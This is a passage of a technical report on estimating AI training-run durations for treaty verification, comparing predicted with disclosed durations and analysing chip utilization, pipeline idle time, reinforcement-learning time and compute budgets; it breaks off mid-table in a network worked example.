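Microsoft used 8-bit arithmetic for the forward pass and half of the backward pass, which together make up two-thirds of the matrix operations. If the B200, like the H100, is twice as fast in 8-bit, the effective peak for this mixture is 3,375 trillion FLOP/s, and utilization falls to 14 percent. Microsoft accepted some of the loss because it required every run to be exactly reproducible, even where this slowed training.

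The comparison with Llama shows that counting chips in H100-equivalents can underestimate training time. A B200 has 2.3 times the 16-bit peak of an H100, but each chip in Microsoft's run did only 15 percent more useful work per second than an H100 did when Meta trained on 16,384 of them. A verifier who converted Microsoft's 8,192 chips into about 18,600 H100-equivalents and applied a utilization figure measured on H100s would have expected the run to take half as long as it did.

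Apertus is a 70-billion-parameter open model from a public supercomputing centre in Switzerland. *Apertus* (2025) puts its training at 6.74e24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens. The developers used Nvidia's Grace-Hopper modules, which contain an AI chip with the same 16-bit peak as the H100. For 4,096 of these modules, the formula gives 48 days.

The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, which is 61 days on 4,096 chips. The developers call this an underestimate because it excludes failures, downtime, loading weights and the poor performance of the early weeks. They estimate that a run would realistically take about 90 days once the system is working properly. That is a forecast for a well-prepared repeat rather than a measurement of the original run, and it is still almost twice as long as the prediction.

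On smaller clusters, the number of chips in use can vary so much that the full stock poorly predicts the duration. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, trained it on a new commercial cluster in Munich, where they had up to 512 B200s. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives a total of about 253,000 chip-hours for training between 24 March and 13 May 2026. Training would have taken 21 days if all 512 chips had worked continuously, but it took 50 days, with an average of 211 chips in use.

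Low utilization can't explain this gap, because a chip that runs for an hour uses one chip-hour however much work it does. The developers must have trained the model on fewer chips for long periods or paused between stages. A government racing to finish a secret model would have good reason to keep all its chips busy, so a verifier should not rely on such delays.

*EngGPT2* (2026) shows the same effect in individual stages. Its developers pre-trained a small model in about 23 days on up to 512 A100s (426 on average), using 235,000 chip-hours at 21 percent of peak. A later stage took another 7 days on only 64 chips. It used about 5 percent of the project's chip-hours but lasted almost a third as long as pre-training.

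EngGPT2 is no better than GPT-4 as an independent test of the formula. Its developers calculated the 5.5e22 FLOP by multiplying chip-hours by the speed per chip, so using their utilization in the formula just gives back their chip-hours. At the standard 40 percent utilization, the formula gives 10 days.

### How large the errors are

The table compares each run's predicted duration, at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, with the best available figure for how long it took. For Soofi S, the prediction is the reported chip-hours divided by the number of chips in the full stock.

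| Run | Chips | FLOP | Predicted days | Actual days | Actual ÷ predicted | Source of the actual duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100 | 3.8e25 | 68 | 78 or more | 1.2 | Disclosed chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 3.3e24 | 47 | 54 | 1.2 | Disclosed chip-hours |
| Apertus 70B | 4,096 Grace-Hopper | 6.7e24 | 48 | 61 to 90 | 1.3 to 1.9 | Chip-hours; developers' estimate |
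| MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 GB200 | 6.2e24 | 9.8 | 21 | 2.2 | Inferred from overhead |
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100 | 2.1e25 (circular) | 78 | 90 to 100 | 1.2 to 1.3 | Leak |
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100 | 6.4e25 (doubtful) | 19 to 47 | 90 to 165 | 1.9 to 8.8 | Outside estimate |
| EngGPT2 | up to 512 A100 | 5.5e22 (circular) | 10 | 23 | 2.3 | Disclosed |
| Soofi S | up to 512 B200 | not used | 21 | 50 | 2.4 | Disclosed dates |

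Only the first four rows test the formula with an independent count of the computation. Those runs took 1.2 to 2.2 times as long as predicted, typically about 1.4 or 1.5 times. The full range would lengthen the reference case from 146 days to roughly 170 to 320.

All four runs took longer than predicted, which is the safer error for a verifier. But four is a small sample, and none of the developers was trying to finish before an inspection. A developer in a hurry might come closer to 40 percent, or exceed it.

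The calculation is quite accurate when given accurate inputs. Including Llama's reported downtime raises the prediction to as much as 75 days, compared with 78 days calculated from the chip-hours. For MAI-Base-1, using the correct utilization and downtime brings the prediction within a day of the inferred duration. Nearly all of the error in the table therefore comes from assuming a standard 40 percent utilization and no failures.

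Someone with full knowledge of a run can make a much better estimate. *MoFa* (2025) presents a detailed performance model that predicted training speed for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 99.6 percent accuracy on 128 chips and 97.65 percent on 1,024. Its inputs include the hardware configuration, how the software divides the model among the chips, the optimizations in use and how faults are handled. A developer can use the simpler method in Nvidia's instructions, which is to time some training steps, convert the result to tokens per second and divide the total number of tokens by that speed. A verifier observing a secret site from outside could not use either method.

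The tests are also well below the scale that matters most for a treaty. The largest independent one, Llama, used a sixth of the reference case's chips and a thirteenth of its computation. Larger runs have taken place, but their developers have published less about them. Epoch could calculate the computation from parameters and dataset size for only seven of the 33 models on its list, and none of those seven came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For some models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no number.

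Partial disclosure is often not enough to work out how long a run took. Meta reported 5.0 million H100-hours for its Llama 4 Scout model, a figure that *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) repeats. Those hours would take 13 days on 16,384 chips or 51 days on 4,096, so they don't give a duration without the chip count. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pre-training, sets a more useful standard. Its criterion for training time requires both the continuous duration and the chip-hours, but one significant figure is enough, so a run of 140 days could be reported as 100.

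The developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 do not appear to have published the parameter counts, token counts, chip counts and dates that this check requires. Unless they publish these figures or show them to inspectors in confidence, any prediction for a run of 5e26 FLOP is an extrapolation from much smaller runs.

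## Why do chips deliver only part of their rated speed?

Most of the error in the tests above came from assuming 40 percent utilization, so a verifier needs to know what utilization developers reach and why. Even when nothing in the cluster breaks, chips usually lose about half their rated speed or more. Some of the loss occurs inside each chip, and the rest comes from dividing one calculation among thousands of chips.

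### Arithmetic below the stated peak

The H100 would reach its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s only if its matrix-multiplication units ran at 1,830 megahertz without pausing. Under a heavy load, the chip lowers its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large 16-bit multiplication continuously on an H100, the clock averaged 1,352 megahertz. That is 74 percent of 1,830 megahertz, so the chip could not have exceeded 74 percent utilization even with its units always busy. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training text, cites a somewhat higher practical limit of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 80 percent of the peak.

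Chips also do some multiplications that don't contribute to the result. The software cuts each matrix into tiles of a fixed size and fills any incomplete tile with zeros, which the chip processes like other numbers. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, Pedersen and colleagues found that this adds 2 to 3 percent to the work on average when the dimensions are multiples of 128, and about 5 percent when they are not. For matrices smaller than 512, it can add more than 50 percent.

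### Operations that wait for memory

An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, based on the specifications in *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025). Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so memory can keep up. Other steps use each number only once or twice. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers, for example, moves six bytes per addition, which takes as long as about 1,800 operations.

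Steps other than matrix multiplication account for only about 0.2 percent of the operations in a standard layer but take up much more of the time. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication takes about 70 percent of the execution time for Llama 3.1 405B. If the chips run at 80 percent of peak speed during that time, utilization can't exceed about 56 percent.

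For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the share is below 50 percent, which by the same arithmetic limits utilization to 40 percent. Its experts are small, so their matrices make poor use of the chip. The software also has to sort tokens by expert, which takes about 9 percent of a layer's time even after optimization. The work also consists of many short operations, which the server's ordinary processor (CPU) has to launch. If the CPU can't keep up, the AI chip sits idle between operations.

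### Idle time in the pipeline

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers put successive groups of layers on different chips, which form a pipeline. The software splits each batch of text into micro-batches and sends them through one after another. At the start of a batch, the later chips are idle until the first micro-batch reaches them. The backward pass runs in the opposite direction, so at the end of the batch the later chips finish first and are idle until the earlier ones finish.

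Engineers call this idle time the bubble. In a pipeline of p stages, each chip is idle for as long as it would take to process p − 1 micro-batches, and it works for as long as it takes to process all m micro-batches in the batch. Narayanan and colleagues therefore give the bubble as:

idle time / working time = (p − 1) / m

With p pipeline stages and m micro-batches, the bubble, the time chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains, takes up (p − 1) / (m + p − 1) of total time. Developers can shrink it by giving each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block, so that the first micro-batch reaches the last chip sooner. With v groups per chip, the ratio of idle time to computing time falls to (p − 1) / (v × m), but the chips must exchange v times as much data between stages.

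*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a dense model, in which every token uses all 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. The pipeline had 8 stages, and the published percentages imply 16 micro-batches. With one group of layers per chip, idle time would have been 7/16 of working time, or 30 percent of total time. Huawei used six groups per chip, which cut idle time to 6.8 percent of the total and shortened each training step by about a quarter.

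### Communication that holds up the arithmetic

Developers often split individual layers among chips as well. In the method Narayanan and colleagues describe, the chips must combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The next operation needs the combined result, so the chips wait unless the software can send one piece of it while calculating another. In their experiments, dividing the model poorly cut training speed by as much as half, even on fast links.

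Training a mixture-of-experts model also requires sending each token to the chips that hold its experts and back. Nvidia's engineers found that in a design like DeepSeek-V3's, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of training time before optimization.

Engineers can recover some of the lost speed through tuning. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 percent utilization for Huawei's 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Tuning had raised utilization by 58.7 percent, so it must have started at about 19 percent. The engineers rearranged the work so that 95 percent of the communication took place during computation. But the largest single gain, about a third of the total, came from reducing delays caused by the servers' CPUs.

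### Adding chips to a batch of fixed size

Beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves each weight update very little. But if a developer adds chips without enlarging the batch, each chip has less work per step and spends a larger share of the time idle in the pipeline bubble.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B is close to a controlled test of this effect. Meta used batches of 2,048 texts of 8,192 tokens each, and one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 chips raised the number of copies from 64 to 128 and cut the texts per copy from 32 to 16. Utilization fell from 43 to 41 percent, which Meta attributes to the smaller number of texts per copy, so doubling the chips made training only 1.9 times as fast.

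The bubble formula accounts for almost exactly this loss. Meta's pipeline had 16 stages, and its description of the layers implies eight single-layer groups per stage. That would make 128 layers, and Meta removed one from each end to leave 126. If each micro-batch was one text, idle time rose from 15/(8 × 32), or 6 percent of working time, to 15/(8 × 16), or 12 percent. That increase alone would lower utilization from 43 to 41 percent.

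The loss would be much larger on the reference case's 100,000 chips. With the same batch and division of the model, each copy would receive only two or three texts. Utilization would fall to 23 to 28 percent, and the run would take about 210 to 250 days instead of 146. A developer could avoid much of this loss with larger batches or a shorter pipeline, but the model may learn less per token from larger batches, and a shorter pipeline needs more memory on each chip.

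Long texts also lower utilization. When Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens, it divided each one among 16 groups of chips, which had to collect data from each other before they could compare tokens across the whole text. Utilization on 16,384 chips fell from 41 to 38 percent, which makes a given amount of computation take 8 percent longer. Meta does not say how much of the drop came from this exchange rather than from other causes, such as uneven document lengths.

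### Why an 8-bit run can finish sooner at lower utilization

Nvidia's engineers timed DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200 chips. Each chip performed 857 trillion useful operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,048 trillion in 8-bit. The 8-bit version was 22 percent faster, so it would finish sooner. But the chip's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit, so utilization fell from 34 percent of the 16-bit peak to 21 percent of the 8-bit peak.

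Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers makes training well under twice as fast because it speeds up only the matrix multiplications. If they take half of each step, doubling their speed saves a quarter of the time and makes training 1.33 times as fast. In tests of large multiplications on a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that the 8-bit versions ran only about 1.84 times as fast as the 16-bit ones. The software also spends extra time rescaling numbers to fit the narrow 8-bit range.

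On a single RTX 4090, a gaming chip, Schultheis and Alistarh measured 71 percent utilization for a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic and 61 percent in 8-bit. The 8-bit run was still 59 percent faster, processing 4,300 tokens per second instead of 2,700. By the paper's operation counts, about 9 percent of the operations stayed in 16-bit, which limits the possible gain to 83 percent, though the paper gives the limit as 90. For a model with half a billion parameters, the gain was only 20 percent, because work not done in 8-bit takes up more of the time in a small model.

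To avoid confusion between formats, some researchers measure every run against the 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this for 4-bit training and explains that the result measures speed, not how busy the 4-bit units are. The result could in principle exceed 100 percent. This convention is useful to a verifier, who can use the 16-bit peak as P for every run.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

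All percentages in this table are shares of the 16-bit peak. Those for Apertus and DeepSeek's own run come from chip-hours, and those marked "benchmark" come from Nvidia's short, carefully tuned tests.

| Model | Design | Chips | Arithmetic | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Dense | 8,192 Ascend | 16-bit | 43%, later 52% |
| Apertus 70B | Dense | 4,096 Grace-Hopper | 16-bit | 32% |
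| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 2,048 H800 | Mostly 8-bit | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (benchmark) | Mixture of experts | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (benchmark) | Mixture of experts | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (benchmark) | Mixture of experts | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B (benchmark) | Mixture of experts | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B (benchmark) | Mixture of experts | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 30% |
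| Pangu Ultra MoE | Mixture of experts | About 6,000 Ascend | 16-bit | 19%, later 30% |
| MAI-Base-1 | Mixture of experts | 8,192 GB200 | 8-bit and 16-bit | 18% |

The GB200 percentages use a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, which Pedersen and colleagues calculate for that chip. This peak is 11 percent above the B200's, so Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 reaches 18 percent here instead of the 20 percent it would reach against the B200's peak.

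Dense models have the highest utilization. ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2 percent on 12,288 chips in 2024, and *Deep Ignorance* reports 56 percent on H100s for much smaller models. Huawei reached 52 percent without Nvidia hardware.

Mixture-of-experts models usually reach 30 to 42 percent of the chips' rated speed when experienced engineers have tuned the software. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached about the same utilization on GB200s as on H100s, so newer chips don't necessarily do worse. But full production runs on new chips can fall far below the benchmarks. Microsoft's reached 18 percent, and the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* reached 21 percent on Nvidia's B300s.

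Two choices by Nvidia's engineers also inflate the benchmarks. They forced the model to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert, which doesn't happen naturally in training. They also counted about 17 percent more operations per token than the rule of 6 gives for DeepSeek-V3. A verifier who calculates C with the rule of 6 should therefore lower the H100 benchmark from 37 to 32 percent.

Over DeepSeek's whole pre-training run, each H800 processed an average of about 1,540 tokens per second, compared with 1,412 in Nvidia's test, even though the H800 has slower links than the chip used there. A capable team can evidently train faster than the manufacturer's published benchmark.

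Most teams do much worse. Pedersen and colleagues found that several of Nvidia's large internal clusters averaged about 20 percent utilization over two weeks. They considered 35 to 50 percent healthy. Across the 608 training jobs in their other comparison, the average was 25 percent, and the nine largest jobs, on 5,888 H100s each, averaged 14 percent. Many of these jobs were probably experiments that nobody had reason to tune, but small mistakes can also go unnoticed. One robotics team had left on a debugging option that made the chips check every exchange through the servers' CPUs. Turning it off made training 2.5 times as efficient.

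Comparable measurements for Google's TPU chips are scarce. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists the same peak for the TPU v5p in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, 459 trillion operations per second, so switching formats would not speed up its matrix multiplications. The newer Ironwood chip's peak doubles from 2,307 trillion in 16-bit to 4,614 trillion in 8-bit. A verifier can use these peaks in the duration formula but would have to use a utilization figure measured on other hardware.

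### Two ranges for the reference case

This evidence suggests that an experienced team with mature software can get 30 to 55 percent of its chips' 16-bit peak speed. The lower end comes from tuned mixture-of-experts models, and the upper end comes from MegaScale and Pangu Ultra. The upper end is less certain because both runs used fewer than 13,000 chips. At these speeds, the reference case would take 106 to 195 days.

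A less experienced team, or a good team using unfamiliar chips or software, can reasonably expect 15 to 30 percent of rated speed. That range covers Huawei's mixture-of-experts model before tuning, the average Nvidia research job, and the Beam and Microsoft runs. At those speeds, the reference case would take 195 to 390 days.

A team can also raise utilization during a run. If the reference case began at Huawei's initial 19 percent, a verifier who measured its speed in the first week would expect it to last about 310 days. Raising utilization to 30 percent at that point would cut the total to about 200 days. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that further work on the same techniques increased utilization by another 35 percent in relative terms.

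The fastest plausible case is a dense model trained mainly in 8-bit arithmetic. 8-bit arithmetic sped up training of Schultheis and Alistarh's 7-billion-parameter model by 59 percent on the single gaming chip and 31 percent on four professional L40S chips. If a large cluster got similar speedups over Meta's 41 percent, it would reach 54 to 65 percent of the 16-bit peak and finish the reference case in 90 to 109 days.

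## Which parts of making a model does the estimate leave out?

The durations given so far cover one continuous pre-training run. Before that run, developers experiment to settle the design, and some of their runs fail. Afterwards, they train the model on long texts, apply reinforcement learning and test it. All of this work can use the same chips, so a project lasts longer than its main run.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published an unusually complete schedule for one model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model.

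| Stage | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training, 5.5 trillion tokens | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5, then 35 |
| Mid-training on selected high-quality text | Two runs of 512 | 1.5 |
| Long-context training | 1,024 | About 1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Four runs of 256 | About 2 |
| Preference tuning and reinforcement learning | Varied | About 7 |

The duration formula gives 30 days for the main run on 1,024 chips at 40 percent utilization, but the run took 44.5 days. It took longer because it used half the cluster at first and lost time to crashes, not because of low utilization, which the developers measured at 41 percent. The later stages added another 11 or 12 days.

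Training on long texts takes more time per token. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, count the chip-hours used to make the same family of models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 100 billion tokens of long-context training took 23,500 chip-hours, about 60 percent more than 100 billion tokens of mid-training. This stage still used only 2 percent as many chip-hours as pre-training.

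Post-training took longer than you would expect from the small amount of computation it used. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times with different settings, because it is hard to predict from theory which settings will suit a new model. Evaluation also took time, since a reasoning model writes long answers to test questions. Of the two days spent on fine-tuning, about 12 hours went to evaluating the candidate models and merging them. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost because of unstable software or hardware.

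### Experiments and failed runs

The 56-day estimate leaves out most of the research, which the institute did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Morrison and colleagues put the total for the whole Olmo 3 family, which includes two sizes and several versions, at 8.34 million H100-hours. The final runs used 1.49 million, and development used the other 82 percent. On 1,024 chips, the final runs would take 60 days, or 339 days with development included. The total excludes another 4.9 million chip-hours on AMD processors, which generated artificial training data.

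Development took 68.5 percent of the chip-hours for pre-training and more than 91 percent for each later stage. The share is lower for pre-training because a large final run uses more compute than many small experiments, while a final fine-tuning run is often no bigger than the trials before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs.

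The amount of experimentation depends on how new the design is. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed the logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Developing the fairly standard language model underneath it took 6.5 times the compute of that model's final training. For the novel speech model, the ratio was about 40.

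In the logs, which exclude the language model, final training used less than 4 percent of the compute. Design and tuning used 71 percent, and debugging and failed runs used almost 14 percent. Another 11 percent went to safety analyses and to experiments that checked design choices for the published paper. A secret project would not publish a paper, so it might use somewhat less compute in total, even for a new design.

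### Why reinforcement learning needs its own estimate

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its own training material. Each step has three parts:

time per step = generation + scoring + update

Generation is the time the model spends writing answers to a batch of tasks. The duration is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps.

Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the computation in the same way, but shares of FLOP are a poor guide to shares of time. Generating a token takes one forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the model trains on every answer once, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP, excluding scoring. In practice, it usually takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that generation takes about 70 percent of each step, scoring 5 to 13 percent and the update 21 to 23 percent.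 In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84 percent of the time for a model learning to program and 91 percent for one learning mathematics.

Generation is slow partly because of memory speed. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips must read the weights from memory again. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it for each answer in progress, or one operation per byte. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it would have to write about 300 answers at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. With only one answer left, it could use at most a third of a percent of its peak speed. Reading stored results from the earlier part of each answer slows it further.

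The longest answers cause most of the waiting because, under the simplest arrangement, the update can't begin until the last answer is finished. In the tasks that *RollPacker* describes, three-quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that such waiting wasted half the chip time on average.

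*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) provides enough detail for a worked example. Its larger model, a mixture-of-experts design with 30 billion parameters, went through 300 steps of reinforcement learning on 16 chips. The median step took 889 seconds, of which 770 went to generation and 119 to everything else:

300 × (770 + 119) = 266,700 seconds, or about 74 hours

The stage actually took 76 hours. The average answer had about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. If one such answer set the length of the whole generation phase, doubling the number of chips would at best halve the remaining 119 seconds of the step, making the step 7 percent shorter. Doubling the chips in pre-training would save far more.

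Engineers can recover part of this time. *TAILROLL* (2026), a method for handling the longest answers, cut generation from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds in a test that allowed 16,000-token answers. The full step fell from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds, so 1,000 steps would take 28 days instead of 36. Developers can also let some chips generate continuously while others update the weights, but the model then trains on answers that a slightly older version wrote. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that this approach reached about the same final performance with less compute, because the chips were idle less.

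The bottleneck remains even with this arrangement. Morrison and colleagues report that when the Olmo developers used it, the chips doing the updates still waited about 75 percent of the time. The model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The updates processed 18.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter for writing and learning from each token, that comes to about 4.8e21 FLOP. Average utilization over the stage's 95,900 chip-hours was therefore about 1.4 percent, compared with 41 percent in pre-training. The true figure would be somewhat higher if the model wrote many answers that the developers discarded.

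### How long reinforcement learning has taken

Disclosed runs have been short compared with pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives times for two reasoning models that DeepSeek built on its V3 model.

| Model | Reported time and chips | Chip-hours | Relative to pre-training chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 198 hours on 512 H800s | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 80 hours on 512 H800s | 41,000 | 1.5% |
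| Olmo 3 Think 32B | About 5 days, later 21 more on 224 chips | 95,900 | 9% |

The two accounts of Olmo 3 don't quite match, because 21 days on 224 chips would already be 113,000 chip-hours. Morrison and colleagues attribute 17 percent of the family's compute, including all the experiments, to reinforcement learning.

The share can be much larger for a developer who starts from someone else's model. *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 chip-hours across both model sizes for its main reinforcement-learning stage, or 2,472 including failed attempts, and 327 for its other training stages.

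Developers of the largest models don't publish comparable figures, but their use of reinforcement learning has grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models and a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Their own largest experiment used 100,000 GB200-hours to train a model with only 8 billion parameters. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training used between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as training the base model.

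Converting a training stage's share of compute into days requires a utilization figure for that stage. If the reference case were followed by reinforcement learning with a tenth as many FLOP, or 5e25, that stage would take 15 days at the 40 percent utilization of pre-training, 29 days at 20 percent, 117 days at 5 percent, and more than a year at Olmo's 1.4 percent. An owner facing a delay that long would presumably improve the software or settle for fewer steps.

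The stage may also consist of several runs. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists in different subjects, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them, instead of running a combined reinforcement-learning stage as it had before. Specialists can train at the same time, so the calendar time depends on how the developer divides the chips among them.

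### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, excluding the cost of serving users, and that roughly $500 million of this went to final runs of released models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The total is based on press reports of investor documents, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed that the $1 billion was half of a two-year cost and counted the full $2 billion for 2024.

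This total depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training time and number of chips are estimates. If chips, days and price were all at the top of Epoch's ranges, that model alone would have cost $1.2 billion, almost a quarter of the research budget. The spending figures are also uncertain, because the investor documents dated from September 2024 and the figures for the last quarter were projections.

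*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) covers OpenAI and two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before listing on the stock exchange. Final training runs made up 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn that the shares of FLOP probably differ, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is more useful for estimating time, because companies rent most of these chips by the hour, so what they spend roughly tracks how long the chips are occupied. But a year's research budget also pays for models that are never released and research meant for later models, so OpenAI's ratio overstates the work behind any single model.

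More recent spending figures don't show how compute is divided between final training runs and other work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI reports commitments of about $50 billion, but that sum covers all of OpenAI's computing.

### The reference case as a whole project

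If r is the chip-time of all other work divided by that of the final run, and everything uses the same chips, then:

project time = final run × (1 + r)

| Chip-time of other work | Length of the project |
|---|---|
| None | 146 days |
| Half the final run | 219 days |
| Three times the final run | 585 days |
| 9.4 times the final run, as in OpenAI's 2024 spending | About 1,520 days |

Anyone repeating a published recipe would be near the top of this table. Ettinger and colleagues used a recipe they had already tested on smaller models, and their whole schedule was about a quarter longer than the main pre-training run. The same increase would lengthen the reference case to 184 days. Even a perfect recipe would leave some tuning to do, because the best settings for reinforcement learning depend on the model.

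Company data give weaker support. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs because they can learn from others' results. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 percent as well, though that figure is a lower bound. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

For a detection window, the safe value of r is zero, because the experiments may have taken place before the agreement began, or other people may have done them and published the results. Any time spent on experiments at a hidden site gives the verifier extra days to notice the site. Reinforcement learning can't be finished in advance, because it needs the pre-trained model, but it can continue on a small part of the stock. DeepSeek used 512 chips for it after pre-training V3 on 2,048. If the response comes during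 this stage, the owner may therefore have already copied the weights elsewhere.

### The required computation as a range

The value of C depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. If the concern is a breach of a legal threshold, C is the threshold in the treaty, such as the draft's 1e24 FLOP for new training runs.

The draft sets an exact limit of 1e23 FLOP on post-training, but the time needed to reach it depends on utilization. 1,000 H100s would take 3 days at 40 percent utilization and 84 days at the 1.4 percent calculated for Olmo 3. The Olmo stage used about a twentieth of the limit.

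Nobody can give a single figure for the computation needed to reach a dangerous capability. Olmo 3's reasoning model performs close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. By the rule of 6, that is about a sixth of the computation. The later Olmo 3.1 version scores higher than Qwen 3 32B on a 2025 mathematics competition (78 against 71) but lower on a test of graduate-level science (58 against 67). Some of the saving came from better data, including text that other models generated, and the token count leaves out the computation used to generate it.

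A similar saving on the reference case would lower C from 5e26 to about 8e25 FLOP and the duration from 146 to 24 days. Further progress in algorithms would lower both again. The error factor of 1.5 for C in the earlier illustration suits a verifier with evidence about the size of a particular run. A verifier who knows only which capability to prevent should allow for an error factor of several in C and plan for the low end of that range.

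## How much does a slow network inside one site lengthen the run?

The reference case assumes 40 percent utilization, which developers have reached on fast, purpose-built networks. A party assembling a hidden stock might obtain the chips but have to connect them with slower equipment. The added time would depend on the network, the model's design and the batch size.

### What the chips send each other

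Chips that share a layer combine their partial results four times per layer for each micro-batch, so developers keep these chips inside one server, where the links are fastest. On an H100, those links carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction.

Most other traffic crosses the network between servers, often at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each chip. Pipeline stages pass activations forward and error signals back. Copies of the model process different texts, and each calculates gradients, which show how the error changes with each weight. The copies must combine their gradients into one update before changing any weights. Mixture-of-experts models also send tokens to and from their experts.

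The standard method for combining gradients is the ring all-reduce. Suppose four chips hold gradients for the same weights. Each chip divides its gradients into four pieces and passes one to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After three rounds, each chip has the complete sum for one piece, and three more rounds carry the finished pieces to all the others. With n chips, each chip receives 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradients, so for a large ring:

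time ≈ 2 × bytes / bandwidth

The exact factor is 1.5 for four chips and 1.99 for 250, so adding copies of the model barely changes the time. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that this factor is the minimum when the chips do the summing themselves. Network switches that do the summing can roughly halve it.

Communication delays the run only when the chips have nothing else to calculate in the meantime:

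step time = computation + max(0, communication − overlap)

Here, overlap is the time the chips can spend on computation that doesn't need the data in transit. Sending activations is easy to overlap with computation, because a chip can work on one micro-batch while sending another. Sending gradients is harder to overlap, because a chip adds them up over all the micro-batches in a step, and a layer's total is final only after the last micro-batch has passed back through it. The summing half of the all-reduce can overlap with that last backward pass, and the distributing half with the first forward pass of the next step.

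### A worked example on 100,000 chips

A dense model with 2 trillion parameters, trained on 42 trillion tokens, needs about 5e26 FLOP by the rule of 6. Suppose it has 100 layers and represents each token by about 41,000 numbers. One copy occupies 400 chips, or 50 servers of eight, so the reference stock of 100,000 H100s holds 250 copies. Each batch has 60 million tokens, so the run takes about 694,000 steps. At 40 percent utilization, the stock processes 3.3 million tokens per second, so each step takes 18.2 seconds.

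| Data | Link | Received by each chip per step | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results within layers | Inside the server | 274 GB | 0.6 seconds |
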